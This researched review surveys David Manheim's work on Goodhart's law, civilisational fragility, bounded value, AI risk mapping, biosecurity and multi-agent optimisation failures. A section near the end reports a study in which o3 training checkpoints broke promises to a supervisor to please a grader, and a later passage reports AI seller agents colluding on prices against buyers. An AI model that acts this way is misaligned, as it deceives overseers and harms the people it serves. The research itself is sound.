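# David Manheim's work on Goodhart's law, multi-agent failures and AI policy

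## Who David Manheim is and how he thinks about measurement and catastrophic risk

David Manheim is a policy researcher and forecaster who works on artificial intelligence, biological risk and how measurement goes wrong. His best-known work, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), written with Scott Garrabrant, classifies the ways a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises for the measure. A 2019 paper extends the subject to several optimisers that interfere with each other. He also founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a small non-profit in Israel.

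Manheim took a PhD in public policy and decision theory at the graduate school of the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute. His subjects there included infectious disease, flood insurance and counter-terrorism finance, according to the Foresight Institute's *2021 Fellow David Manheim*. According to another Foresight profile, *David Manheim*, he was one of the original "superforecasters" of the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting competition held by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, and was formerly in the top 100 on the prediction site Metaculus. He began founding ALTER in 2021. In 2022 it announced that it had funding and planned to build an academic and policy community in Israel around preventing catastrophic and existential risks (ALTER, 2022). He became its full-time director of research and policy in 2023 (ALTER). *Building less-flawed metrics* (October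 2023) also lists his affiliation with the Technion in Haifa. By mid-2026 ALTER was working mainly on AI policy and standards. It described its funding as tentative through the end of 2028, pending new grants, chiefly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

### Goals, metrics and the reasons for measuring

A goal is what a person or organisation actually wants. A metric is a measurable stand-in for that goal, used to make decisions. Optimising a metric means pushing it as far as it will go. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn mathematics but cannot observe learning directly, so it sets a test. If it rewards teachers for higher scores, they start optimising the score. Some will teach more mathematics, but others will teach pupils to plug each multiple-choice answer back into the equation until one fits, which raises the marks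 of pupils who cannot solve the equation themselves.

The economist Charles Goodhart described the pattern in 1975. Manheim and Garrabrant quote him as saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when pressure is put on it "for control purposes". This collapse is the Goodhart effect. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social indicators in 1976. In the sentence quoted in the online note *Goodhart's Law*, he warned that "The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more open it becomes to corruption and the more likely it is to distort the process it monitors. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) treats the two as independent discoveries and puts Campbell's first, although Goodhart's is usually given the earlier date.

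Organisations keep measuring anyway, and Manheim explains why in *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard* (2016), an essay for the blog Ribbonfarm. It opens with his three-year-old son, who wanted to know whether a piece of paper would fit in an envelope. Manheim tried to show him how to measure both widths, but the boy could not follow and eventually just tried the paper, which did not fit. Comparing two things using numbers is a learned skill, and Manheim thinks adults bother with it because their intuition is fallible, they cannot always trust each other, and the systems they run are too complex to take in whole.

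Manheim is undecided about intuition. Daniel Kahneman showed that gut decisions have systematic biases, while Gary Klein found firefighters making excellent decisions without metrics. Manheim leans towards Douglas Hubbard's view that even a fuzzy measurement counts if it tells you more than you knew, but he adds that a good enough measurement is sometimes not worth obtaining, and he has no simple rule for telling when. The usefulness of a measurement can also depend on trust. A test score lets a stranger check a student's boast, but a salesman's statistics help an employer only if the employer trusts whoever compiled them. Testing companies deal with this by having different people write, supervise and grade an exam, which works but makes the system more expensive and complicated.

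Manheim thinks metrics do damage when the systems they measure are complex. In an economy of *n* people and *g* kinds of goods, a full description of who has what needs (*n* − 1) × *g* numbers, since the last person gets whatever remains. For 1,000 people and 100 goods that is 99,900 numbers, which an economist who ranks allocations by "social utility" reduces to one. A single number also leaves out causes. In Manheim's example of two consecutive statistics courses at Carnegie Mellon University, the grade in the first course helps to predict the grade in the second, even if nobody knows why. But inflating the first grade doesn't raise the second, which depends on what students learned in the first course. He argues that people make this mistake because they come to treat the score as the thing it measures, much as they speak of IQ as a feature of a person.

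Manheim goes too far in concluding that, because nobody can get a metric exactly right, pressure on it will always drive it away from the goal. His argument shows that a gap exists and that optimisation can widen it, but how fast this happens, and whether the loss ever outweighs the gain, depends on the case. He partly concedes this early in the essay, where he remarks that the world seems on the whole to have improved wherever metrics have spread.

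### The fragile world hypothesis

A firm that cuts costs is also optimising a metric, one that tends to leave out how well the firm would survive a shock. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim asks what happens when a whole civilisation does this. He builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black ball by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. Manheim proposes that even without a black ball, if technological development continues indefinitely, the white and grey balls will produce a system so fragile that a shock sufficient for complete collapse becomes nearly certain.

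He uses "complexity" here to mean dependence. If a system needs every one of its components, and these fail independently at rates F₁, F₂ and so on, the system fails at the rate 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)… If each component fails 1% of the time, a system with ten components fails about 10% of the time, and one with a hundred fails about 63% of the time. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and a farmer who lost one of these could often borrow from a neighbour. A modern farm depends on satellite positioning, chip factories and remote servers. Its neighbours depend on them too, so they are less able to help when one fails.

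The case for ever-growing fragility rests on three assumptions, and Manheim says that the failure of any one would refute the hypothesis:

- New technology keeps trading resilience for efficiency in at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport.
- Economic growth keeps absorbing human effort. If resources became overabundant, robustness would be cheap and people would buy it.
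- Fragility stays hard to spot. If engineers could foresee each failure, they could install a specific backup for it.

Collapse also requires that the complex systems have no simpler replacement, which Manheim says can happen when production lines are scrapped and workers retire with their skills. Failures must be rare enough for people to build well past the point of safety before anything breaks. When something does break, the failure must either spread from system to system or strike many systems at once through a shared weak point. His best example of a shared weak point is metallic car paint. Carmakers had tried to protect themselves against supply failures, but when the 2011 tsunami closed one Japanese factory, they found that all their paint suppliers bought pigment from it.

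Manheim gives an economic reason why nobody would fix this. The most a firm can lose is its own existence, but its failure also harms everyone who depends on it, so it spends less on safety than society would want. Resilience is a public good, and markets undersupply it. Moderate spending on safety may even make things worse, because it prevents the small failures that would have exposed the problem but not the large ones.

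The dangers Bostrom describes come largely from what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition: weak policing, weak global governance, and widely varied motives among people who might obtain a terrible technology. Manheim agrees that global governance and restraint on technology would help, but better policing and fewer malicious people would not, since nobody in Manheim's scenario means any harm. He wants research funders to favour technologies that add resilience.

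Computer networks are an obvious counterexample, because they are enormously complex and keep running even though their parts fail all the time. Manheim replies that engineers designed them to survive expected faults, then trimmed the backups to the cheapest adequate level, which leaves them exposed to unexpected faults. This is a fair reply, but it implies that fragility depends on incentives and design, not on complexity alone. A harder problem is that collapse requires failures to be rare enough that nobody learns from them, yet connected enough to bring down everything, and these conditions are in tension. Manheim acknowledges that complete collapse would be vanishingly unlikely if failures were uncorrelated, and his evidence for correlation consists of disruptions that people recovered from, such as an outage at the software company Salesforce that briefly stopped sales work across several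 industries. The word "indefinitely" is also a problem, because with any constant yearly chance of collapse, however small, collapse becomes almost certain eventually. The hypothesis therefore adds something new only if the yearly chance rises, and Manheim estimates neither the chance nor its growth.

This omission is striking for a forecaster, but deliberate. Manheim thinks existing methods for estimating existential risks are unsuited to systemic or unknown risks, and he calls estimating those risks an open problem. He adopts risk researcher Seth Baum's view that few threats are completely unquantifiable, but that resilience is a useful aim where estimates are poor. He therefore recommends cheap precautions now. He does not say how this risk ranks against others, and because he gives no date for it, events up to late 2026 cannot show whether he is right.

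### Whether the stakes can be infinite

Ranking risks requires both a probability and a value for what is at stake, and some philosophers allow that value to be infinite. This breaks ordinary reasoning, because an action with any chance of an infinite payoff has infinite expected value, and nothing else about it matters. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that physics as currently understood rules out such payoffs.

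They start with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world economy would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. In that time, travelling at the speed of light, humanity could reach only roughly the Milky Way. If it turned the galaxy's entire mass into people at once, each producing a million dollars of value a year, the return on everything humanity could invest today would be about 0.08% a year. If each person produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year instead, the return would still be only 0.3%. In the long run, the reachable volume of space grows at most with the cube of time, so any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds it.

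The second step also covers value that isn't economic. A value can matter for a decision only if some physical thing, such as a brain or a computer, compares it with other values. A finite region holds finite matter and finite information, at most about 10⁶⁶ bits per cubic centimetre. It therefore has finitely many possible states, and the best can be only finitely many steps above the worst.

Sandberg and Manheim argue that in a finite universe, finite numbers can always represent the view that one good is infinitely better than another. Suppose a universe can contain at most M units each of goods A, B and C, and a person prefers one more A to any amount of B, and one more B to any amount of C. Sandberg and Manheim assign a value of 1 to each C, M + 1 to each B and M² + 1 to each A. The value for A is slightly too small. If M = 10, one A scores 101, while ten Bs and ten Cs together score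 120. Raising A's value to (M + 1)², here 121, fixes the error, and their conclusion still holds.

It holds only when the outcomes are certain. Someone who puts A above everything would presumably also prefer a one-in-a-million chance of A to a guaranteed C, but if A is worth only 121 points, that chance is worth less than C. The argument therefore also needs a lower limit on probabilities. Sandberg and Manheim imagine Robert, who gives himself a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of receiving $100 billion and prefers that chance to a certain dollar. Bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows might shift the odds by a factor of 10⁵⁰, but he would still have to conclude that the money had not arrived. They say it is absurd to choose an outcome one could never believe in, and that because evidence is physical and therefore finite, decisions should ignore probabilities below some minimum.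 This is the weakest step, because people can care whether something happens without caring whether they will ever be able to know it, as people who write wills do.

Even if the whole argument holds, it is less useful for practical reasoning than one might hope. The limits are so large that a tiny probability of an enormous but finite payoff can still outweigh everything else. Sandberg and Manheim also admit that any chance they are wrong about physics makes the expected value infinite again. Their best answer is that the usual reasons for strictly following expected value depend on being able to hedge a bet or repeat it many times, and nobody can do either with a bet on which physical laws are true.

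### Mapping disagreements about AI risk

People who argue about AI catastrophe often each end up giving a single probability, and two people who answer 5% and 50% may not know which underlying claims they disagree about. The *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), which Manheim led with Daniel Eth and Aryeh Englander, tried to identify those claims. It extends a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah into a network in which each node is an uncertain claim and each arrow means that learning about one claim should change the probability of the next, even if the first doesn't cause the second.

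One chain in the map starts with whether advanced AI will act as an agent with its own aims. That affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors, which affects how suddenly its abilities might grow and therefore the chance of catastrophe. If two people both give the first claim an 80% chance, but one puts rapid self-improvement at 10% given that claim and the other puts it at 70%, their estimates that both will happen are 8% and 56%. The map shows that they disagree only about the second step. It ends with two kinds of disaster. In one, a misaligned system or coalition gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and in the other, humans lose control more slowly, without any seizure of power. The map also includes two ways to avoid these disasters, which are aligning the system beforehand and correcting it along the way.

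The team planned to collect probabilities from experts and run them through the network to get estimates for timelines, disasters and the value of different safety strategies. While the work was under way, Englander wrote that they had not got to much of the quantitative part or to the formal elicitation. The 2022 summary report presents the qualitative map and a first software version that can take probabilities. This is useful to someone who wants to know what a dispute is about, but it cannot show which disagreement most affects the final answer, which a funder choosing between research programmes would want to know.

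### Biological risk

Manheim's work on biological risk is more concrete. From 2024 he consulted for RAND, as part of his job at ALTER, on biological threats and what AI adds to them. This work had ended by mid-2026. He and his colleagues also estimated the cost of a metagenomic monitoring system for Israel. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can detect a pathogen that nobody was looking for, which makes it a defence against the kind of unexpected fault described in the fragile world paper. ALTER published a paper on such a system in 2026 and argues that Israel would be a good place for a pilot because it is small and has advanced hospitals and expertise in computational genomics.

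The dispute over how much AI adds to the risk of biological weapons is mainly about tacit knowledge, the laboratory skill that people learn by practice and not from text. If making a weapon depends on it, a chatbot helps an amateur very little. Brent and McKelvey reject this argument in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) reports controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a frontier AI model. The trials tested planning rather than production, and the bomb required chemistry rather than biology, but both findings count against relying on tacit knowledge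 as a barrier. The Belfer Center at Harvard considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the near-term danger and AI-assisted design of pathogens the graver one later. In a report covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), RAND calls the risk potentially catastrophic yet manageable and sets out nine ways to reduce it.

Manheim has spoken about the subject to diplomats, at a side event of the Biological Weapons Convention meeting in December 2025, and to Israeli officials. The same month, *Aspects of Preventing the Leakage of Biological Pathogens* (2025), a report by Israel's State Comptroller, examined how the country keeps pathogens, and the knowledge needed to turn them into weapons, from getting out. Manheim then spoke about when to worry about malicious uses of AI, and what to do about them, at the annual seminar of the Ministry of Health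 council that regulates research on disease agents. According to ALTER, he thinks Israel's biosecurity rules will have to adapt to AI-enabled threats. The talk led to discussions about updating the country's laws, but the war has put much of that work on hold.

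## How a measure fails when one party optimises it

Goodhart and Campbell both described measures failing under pressure, but neither distinguished the ways this happens. Scott Garrabrant did so in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a blog post that proposes four mechanisms and illustrates each with basketball. Tall people tend to be better players, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches, and a random seven-footer would probably be worse (regressional). The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk, so he would have struggled to play (extremal). Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller has confused a correlation with a cause (causal). Aspiring professionals may lie about their height (adversarial).

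Manheim and Garrabrant turned this list into a model in 2018. A regulator, meaning whoever has the goal, faces a system that can be in many states. Each state s has a goal value G(s), which the regulator doesn't know well enough to act on, and a metric value M(s), which it knows well enough to use instead. The regulator sets a threshold c and keeps only the states where M(s) is at least c, so raising c means optimising harder. They also divided extremal failure into two forms and causal failure into three. Of all the variants, only adversarial failure needs a second party with aims of its own.

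### Noise and extremes

In the regressional variant, the metric M equals the goal G plus random noise, so selecting high scores selects for high noise as well as high goal values. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so the expected goal value for a given score is M/2. For example, a case that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact metric also selects for its error.

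It is also the mildest variant. A higher score still means a higher expected goal value, so Garrabrant advises choosing the top scorer but expecting it to fall short of its score. Someone with a second metric whose errors are independent of the first one's can choose with one metric and estimate the result with the other. Machine-learning researchers do this when they hold back part of their data for testing.

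Extremal failure occurs when selection pushes a system beyond the range in which anyone checked the metric. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, the same relationship between metric and goal holds everywhere, but the regulator has learned a simplified version of it. Suppose the goal is x − 0.01x² and the regulator has only seen values of x between 0 and 5. The squared term never exceeds 0.25 in that range, so x alone looks like an excellent metric. But the goal peaks at 25 when x is 50 and falls back to 0 when x is 100.

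The other form is a change of regime, where the relationship itself differs between regions, so even a perfect fit to the data observed in one region fails in another. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit, which changes the relationship between readings and storm damage. The relationship between height and wind speed also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere.

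Garrabrant distinguishes regressional from extremal failure using two correlated normal variables, one for the metric and one for the goal. If their values have no limit, only regressional error occurs. If every possible point instead lies inside a large circle around the average, drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest metric improves both values at first. With enough draws, though, the chosen point ends up at the edge of the circle, where the metric is at its maximum and the goal is only average.

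### When the regulator's own action breaks the link

Causal failure requires the regulator to act on the system instead of just choosing among its states. A developer may have an accurate map of wind speeds and build windmills where the wind is strongest, but if it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the map is no longer right. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways this can happen:

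- The regulator acts on a shared cause of the metric and the goal. Suppose pupils take two tests and their scores correlate. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, one of the traits behind both scores changes, and the remaining correlation is likely to be weaker.
- The regulator acts on an intermediary between the goal and the metric. Teaching pupils to plug multiple-choice answers back into the equation works this way, because it produces right answers without the learning that would normally lead to them.
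- The regulator changes the metric itself, as when a teacher alters grades.

If the regulator merely selects on the basis of a mistaken belief about causes, Manheim and Garrabrant class the resulting failure as regressional or extremal rather than causal, because the mistake adds noise or hides a change of regime.

Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it goes away when someone looks for cases with a high metric instead of producing them. The shared-cause example doesn't fit this test neatly. Suppose a school admits only pupils who already have excellent test-taking skills. These skills now vary less among its pupils, so the correlation between the two sets of scores weakens, much as it would after training. Manheim and Garrabrant say that selecting for a fixed shared cause resembles extremal failure. The same statistical pattern is therefore causal if the school trained its pupils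 and extremal if it selected them. The labels partly describe what the regulator did, as well as what happened to the numbers, which is still useful to a regulator deciding what to do differently.

### Causal mistakes in AI systems

In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim (2018) draws six conclusions from the classification, four of which he regards as restatements of familiar points. Nobody should let a system optimise a fixed metric without limit. A system exploring new options should not move far into untested territory before someone checks the results by other means. Inferring causes takes a lot of computation and data, and building AI won't change that. Small causal errors can do enormous harm, especially if the harm takes a long time to appear. In his example, China killed birds for eating crops, but the birds also ate pests.

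He thinks the remaining two conclusions are less well appreciated. One is that causal mistakes should mostly appear when AI systems are fully deployed, not when developers test them. People usually choose which actions current systems can take, using their own understanding of what causes what, and test environments are simple and well specified. A system can only make a serious causal mistake once it acts freely on something that nobody fully understands, and the mistake may not be obvious until the action is complete.

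Limiting a system's impact may also not help. The system has to predict an action's impact before it can limit it, and it predicts with the same faulty causal model that led it to choose the action. If it doesn't know that the birds eat pests, killing them looks like a low-impact way to protect crops. A person who approves the plan based on its predicted outcome is in the same position. This is a good argument against limits that depend on predicted effects. It is weaker against cruder limits, such as denying a system access to certain tools, although somebody must still know which tools are dangerous. Manheim exempts systems that only answer questions.

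One commenter thought existing research programmes already dealt with this, since a good decision-maker would know about causal failure and act cautiously where the risk was high. Manheim was not convinced that anyone was working on it, but conceded that an AI might recognise where it doesn't understand causes and take extra care. Another commenter suggested asking the AI to explain how its plan would affect the metric. If the plan was to raise people's happiness scores by hacking the questionnaire, a human could see the problem without understanding the hack. Manheim replied that people often don't understand the domain well enough for this.

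Manheim gave weaker support for his claim that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. A commenter asked in what sense this was true, since one can embed an NP-hard problem in almost any description of the world. Manheim linked to one paper and said that computational complexity was not his area. His practical point depends more on data. He argues that even randomised trials cannot establish causal structure well unless they cover every combination of factors, and 20 factors that can each be present or absent have over a million combinations. This is too pessimistic where most factors don't interact, but a regulator may not know in advance which ones do.

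The post also calls causal failure "always a mistake of understanding", while the 2018 paper says that it can happen without uncertainty or misunderstanding. The windmill example supports the paper, because a developer can know that windmills slow the wind and still find the old map useless after building them.

### Selection and control

The 2018 model describes optimisation as picking states with high scores, but a missile doesn't find its target that way. *Selection vs Control* (Abram Demski, 2019) therefore divides optimisation into two kinds. In selection, a process can try many options, get feedback on each and output the best. In control, it follows a single path, and every decision affects the options that remain. The two often occur together. For example, a chess program plays only one game, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones. Demski tried several sharper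 definitions, found exceptions to them, and said he was probably still somewhat confused.

Manheim applied the distinction between selection and control to his own categories in a series of posts in 2019, using a rocket as the main example. Engineers use selection when they compare simulated designs, and the guidance system uses control in flight. He thinks regressional and extremal failure are the main dangers in selection. A search for the most fuel-efficient route might choose a slingshot around the sun that would kill the astronauts, because nobody included their survival in the metric. A search for the lightest rocket might remove so much weight that it creates a structural weakness that appears only in untested conditions.

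Causal failure matters more in control, because a controller cannot reset the world and try again. It can still affect selection if the tests change what the engineers are testing, as when debris from earlier launches endangers later ones. Causal failure can also occur with little optimisation. In another of Manheim's examples, someone trying to catch more water moves a cup next to a wall and accidentally breaks it.

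A commenter questioned whether the classification applies to controllers, except perhaps in the causal case. In selection, an observer can compare the process's metric with its designer's goal. A controller may contain no explicit metric, so an observer has to guess what it is "trying" to do before saying that it has failed. The commenter later softened this, saying that controllers were a more complicated case, and Manheim agreed that the ideas were still fuzzy. Neither explained how to identify the metric of a controller that doesn't represent one.

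### Whether noise counts as a Goodhart effect

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* (2019) argues that regressional error isn't a Goodhart effect. Choosing basketball players by height gives imperfect results because height is an imperfect guide to ability, but it was imperfect before anyone used it and is no worse a guide among the very tall. The post proposes reserving Goodhart's name for failures beyond the error expected from an imperfect measure. In a comment, Manheim pointed to his later work without defending the category directly.

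In the earlier example with normal distributions, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all cases. It is only about 0.27 among cases that score above 4, because their scores lie close together while the scatter in G around any given score is unchanged. That fall arguably counts as the collapse that defines a Goodhart effect, but each additional point of M still predicts half a point of G, as before. In this case the objection is right, and "regressional Goodhart" is ordinary imprecision that makes people expect too much.

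El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of optimising a noisy metric depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where optimising the metric too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to errors that depend on the goal and added a "benign" outcome, in which the correlation between metric and goal among top scorers falls towards zero but the expected goal value keeps rising.

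Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the goal and the error are normally distributed, the expected goal value above a high threshold m is roughly m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives m/2 again. Since a + c is also the covariance between the goal and the metric, the formula implies that a metric that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful in this model.

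Their example of the strong law has heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest when the goal value is small. In its simplest version, the average goal value is 1, but it is only about 0.01 among cases that score above 100 on the metric. The example is rather contrived. Cases with a goal value of 0.1 score about 11 on average, while those with a goal value of 1 score about 3, so anyone who had compared them would have rejected the metric at the start. But it shows a gap in the 2018 classification. Selecting for the difference between metric and goal can be harmless or ruinous, and a regulator can't tell which to expect from the label "regressional" without also knowing how large the errors can get and whether they depend on the goal.

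### Systems that pursue the grader's approval

The commenter who questioned the application to controllers had also never been comfortable fitting wireheading, where a system tampers with its own reward signal, into any of the four variants. A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by strengthening behaviour that a grader scores highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training teaches models to pursue the grader's approval itself. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

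Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain tool and then breaking that promise. Among the late versions, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

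Later versions might simply follow any document more readily. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and fictional EU law, but changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. This is fairly good evidence that the training run increased reward-seeking, although it was only one run and most of the tasks were short.

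Manheim and Garrabrant's classification helps to explain how such a model arises. Developers want certain behaviour but select for high scores, and working out what the grader rewards is a good way to score highly under almost any grader. But the classification cannot identify the problem while the grader still rewards what the developers want, because its goal (G) and metric (M) depend only on the state of the world. A model that keeps promises because its developers want it to produces the same states as one that keeps them because the grader rewards it, so the two models have the same G and the same M.

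When the grader's preferences differ from the developers', the failure resembles a change of regime, except that it depends on the model's beliefs and need not involve an extreme score. Adversarial failure is a closer fit, because the model acts on its own aim. Conversely, a program that circled endlessly in a boat-racing game, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race, is a clear case of a metric failing, but Højmark and colleagues do not count it because it had no awareness of being graded.

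### Matching remedies to failures

Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* collects practical remedies, most of which suit one variant better than the others. The remedy for regressional error is a metric closer to the goal, often one that combines several measures. A team could judge players on height, athleticism, skill and experience together. In the example with normal distributions, if four measures have independent errors and average 4, the expected goal value is 3.2, compared with 2 for a single measure. The gain disappears if the measures share the same weakness, as when pupils are tested in more subjects but cheat on every test.

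Manheim suggests limiting maximisation to address extremal failure. A company can pay salespeople a bonus for reaching a target instead of rewarding every extra sale, which gives them less reason to pester customers. It should also watch for signs that the metric is drifting from the goal, such as a fall in repeat sales. But limits can cause problems too. Manheim reports that after regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible and may have ended up working them harder than before.

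Avoiding causal failure requires an explicit account of how the metric leads to the goal before anyone attaches a reward to it. If a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and starts giving marks for questions, pupils will ask more, including some that waste the class's time. Thinking through why questions go with learning would expose the mistake in advance, but Manheim argues that causes are difficult to infer, which suggests that this approach will often fail in complicated systems.

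Several of his other remedies are for people who game the metric. Designers can keep it secret, randomise its weights or choose part of it after people have acted, but all of these can seem unfair, and people gradually work out what earns rewards even when the metric is secret. He also discusses systems with several goals, whereas the 2018 model gives the regulator only one. Schools, for example, are supposed to prepare pupils for work, make them curious and turn them into informed citizens, and no choice of metric will settle how much each of these matters. He recommends settling that through structured discussion and compromise.

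Manheim's last option is to stop measuring when the incentives do more harm than good. This can be hard to stick to, because people find new uses for a number once it exists. The UK's phonics check, for example, started as a way to find young children at risk of reading difficulties and became a way to grade their teachers and schools.

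## How several optimising agents make each other fail

In adversarial failure, the last of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants, an agent with other aims knows which metric the regulator is optimising and exploits that knowledge. For example, some electricity markets set prices with a known optimisation procedure, so a company that owns power plants can schedule maintenance to push prices up. Manheim (2019) writes in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that Enron did this legally.

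Manheim and Garrabrant model this with two metrics. The regulator uses M_R = G_R + X, its goal plus an error X. The agent sees this choice and then selects states by M_A = G_A × X, its own goal multiplied by the regulator's error. Suppose G_A and X are each either +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and G_R is the same in all of them. The agent keeps the states where M_A is +1. G_A and X are both +1 in half of these and both −1 in the other half, so on average the agent has gained nothing. The regulator then picks the remaining states with the highest M_R, which are those where X is +1. G_A is also +1 in all of these, so the regulator's selection achieves the agent's goal.

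Manheim and Garrabrant say that if X is normally distributed, G_A and M_A are uncorrelated across the full set of states. If G_A and X are independent, this holds only when X has a mean of zero. The covariance of G_A and M_A is the mean of X times the variance of G_A, so a positive average error makes the agent's metric positively correlated with its goal from the start. For example, if G_A has mean 0, X has mean 1 and both have variance 1, the correlation is 0.71. The mechanism works either way, but the agent is harder to catch when the correlation is zero, because its choice of metric then looks unrelated to its interests.

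The regulator can also cause the problem by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story about British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras. In the story, people bred cobras to collect the reward, and India ended up with more of them than before. In the model, the incentive adds the regulator's metric, M_R, to the agent's goal. The agent then finds a cause of the metric that the regulator had ignored or assumed was fixed, such as cobra breeding, and changes it. In a non-causal version, the agent selects among existing cases. For instance, a hospital that earns a bonus for its survival rate might turn away the sickest patients.

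### Why other agents are hard to model

The 2019 paper extends this to any number of agents, each optimising its own metric. Manheim posted an earlier version in October 2018 as *Overoptimization Failures and Specification Gaming in Multi-agent Systems*. In the published version, he defines a multi-agent failure as a case where an agent that could have done well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. This can happen without anyone intending harm and without the system as a whole failing.

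This definition leaves out some outcomes that most people would call failures. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight AI agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. This hurt buyers but benefited the sellers, so it isn't a multi-agent failure in Manheim's sense.

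Manheim uses poker to explain why other agents are so hard to deal with. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and everyone shares five cards on the table. With two players, there are 2.8 × 10¹² possible deals. Manheim gives 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for three players and 4.1 × 10¹⁸ for four, but he divides by 2P for P players instead of 2ᴾ. The correct figures are about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 2.1 × 10¹⁸, though the error doesn't affect his argument. With betting, even a simplified two-player game has a complexity of around 10¹⁸, several hundred thousand times the number of two-player deals.

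A bet reveals something about a player's cards unless it is a bluff. So besides handling the large number of possibilities, each player must model how the others decide, including how they will interpret its own bets. Game theory usually handles this by assuming that players are rational and know each other's objectives. In a companion post, *Multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, Manheim calls these assumptions impossible in practice.

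He then argues that every agent's model is simpler than the world. He relies on Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system, and infers that control will be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the model. Other agents are part of the system, so an agent's model of them will be wrong somewhere. Some AI systems don't model other agents at all and treat their behaviour as noise. Optimisation can then fail in any of the single-agent ways, either by accident or because another agent exploits the mistake.

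### The five modes

Manheim sorts these failures into five modes:

- In accidental steering, several agents together change a system in a way that at least one of them didn't anticipate, which sets off a single-agent failure. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology book cost more than $23 million.
- In coordination failure, agents clash even though their goals are compatible. Scientists who all want research to advance may spend so much effort competing for a fixed pool of grants that less research gets done.
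- In adversarial optimisation, an opponent exploits gaps in the victim's model of how others can influence the system. A chess engine may learn which openings its rival plays worst and choose those.
- In input spoofing and filtering, an opponent gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence from it. A seller can post fake reviews or discourage unhappy customers from leaving real ones.
- In goal co-option, an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on or relies on, and uses this to change the victim's reward function, data or output. For example, an attacker can severely damage a classifier by changing a limited number of the labels it learns from.

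Accidental steering can happen even when all the agents want the same thing. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent sets a number, which is also its metric, and cannot see the other agents' numbers. Leaving out a constant, the value of their shared goal is the total of all the numbers if that total is no more than a threshold, and minus the total if it is higher. Suppose there are five agents and the threshold is 12. At 2 each, the total and the value of the goal are both 10. At 3 each, every agent's metric has gone up by half, but the total is 15 and the value of the goal is −15. If the agents move from 2 to 3 one at a time, the first two moves raise the value to 11 and then 12, and the third drops it to −13.

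Manheim says the agents have no obvious way to stay below the threshold. But if they knew the threshold and how many agents there were, each could stop at 2.4. His stronger point is that people often don't discover such limits until they have crossed them. Fishing crews in different regions, for example, may each see only their local catch until the whole fish population collapses.

In Manheim's model of coordination failure, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then use their remaining money to exploit it. If two agents with 10 each both bid 4, each gets half the resource and has 6 left. If both bid 1, each still gets half but has 9 left.

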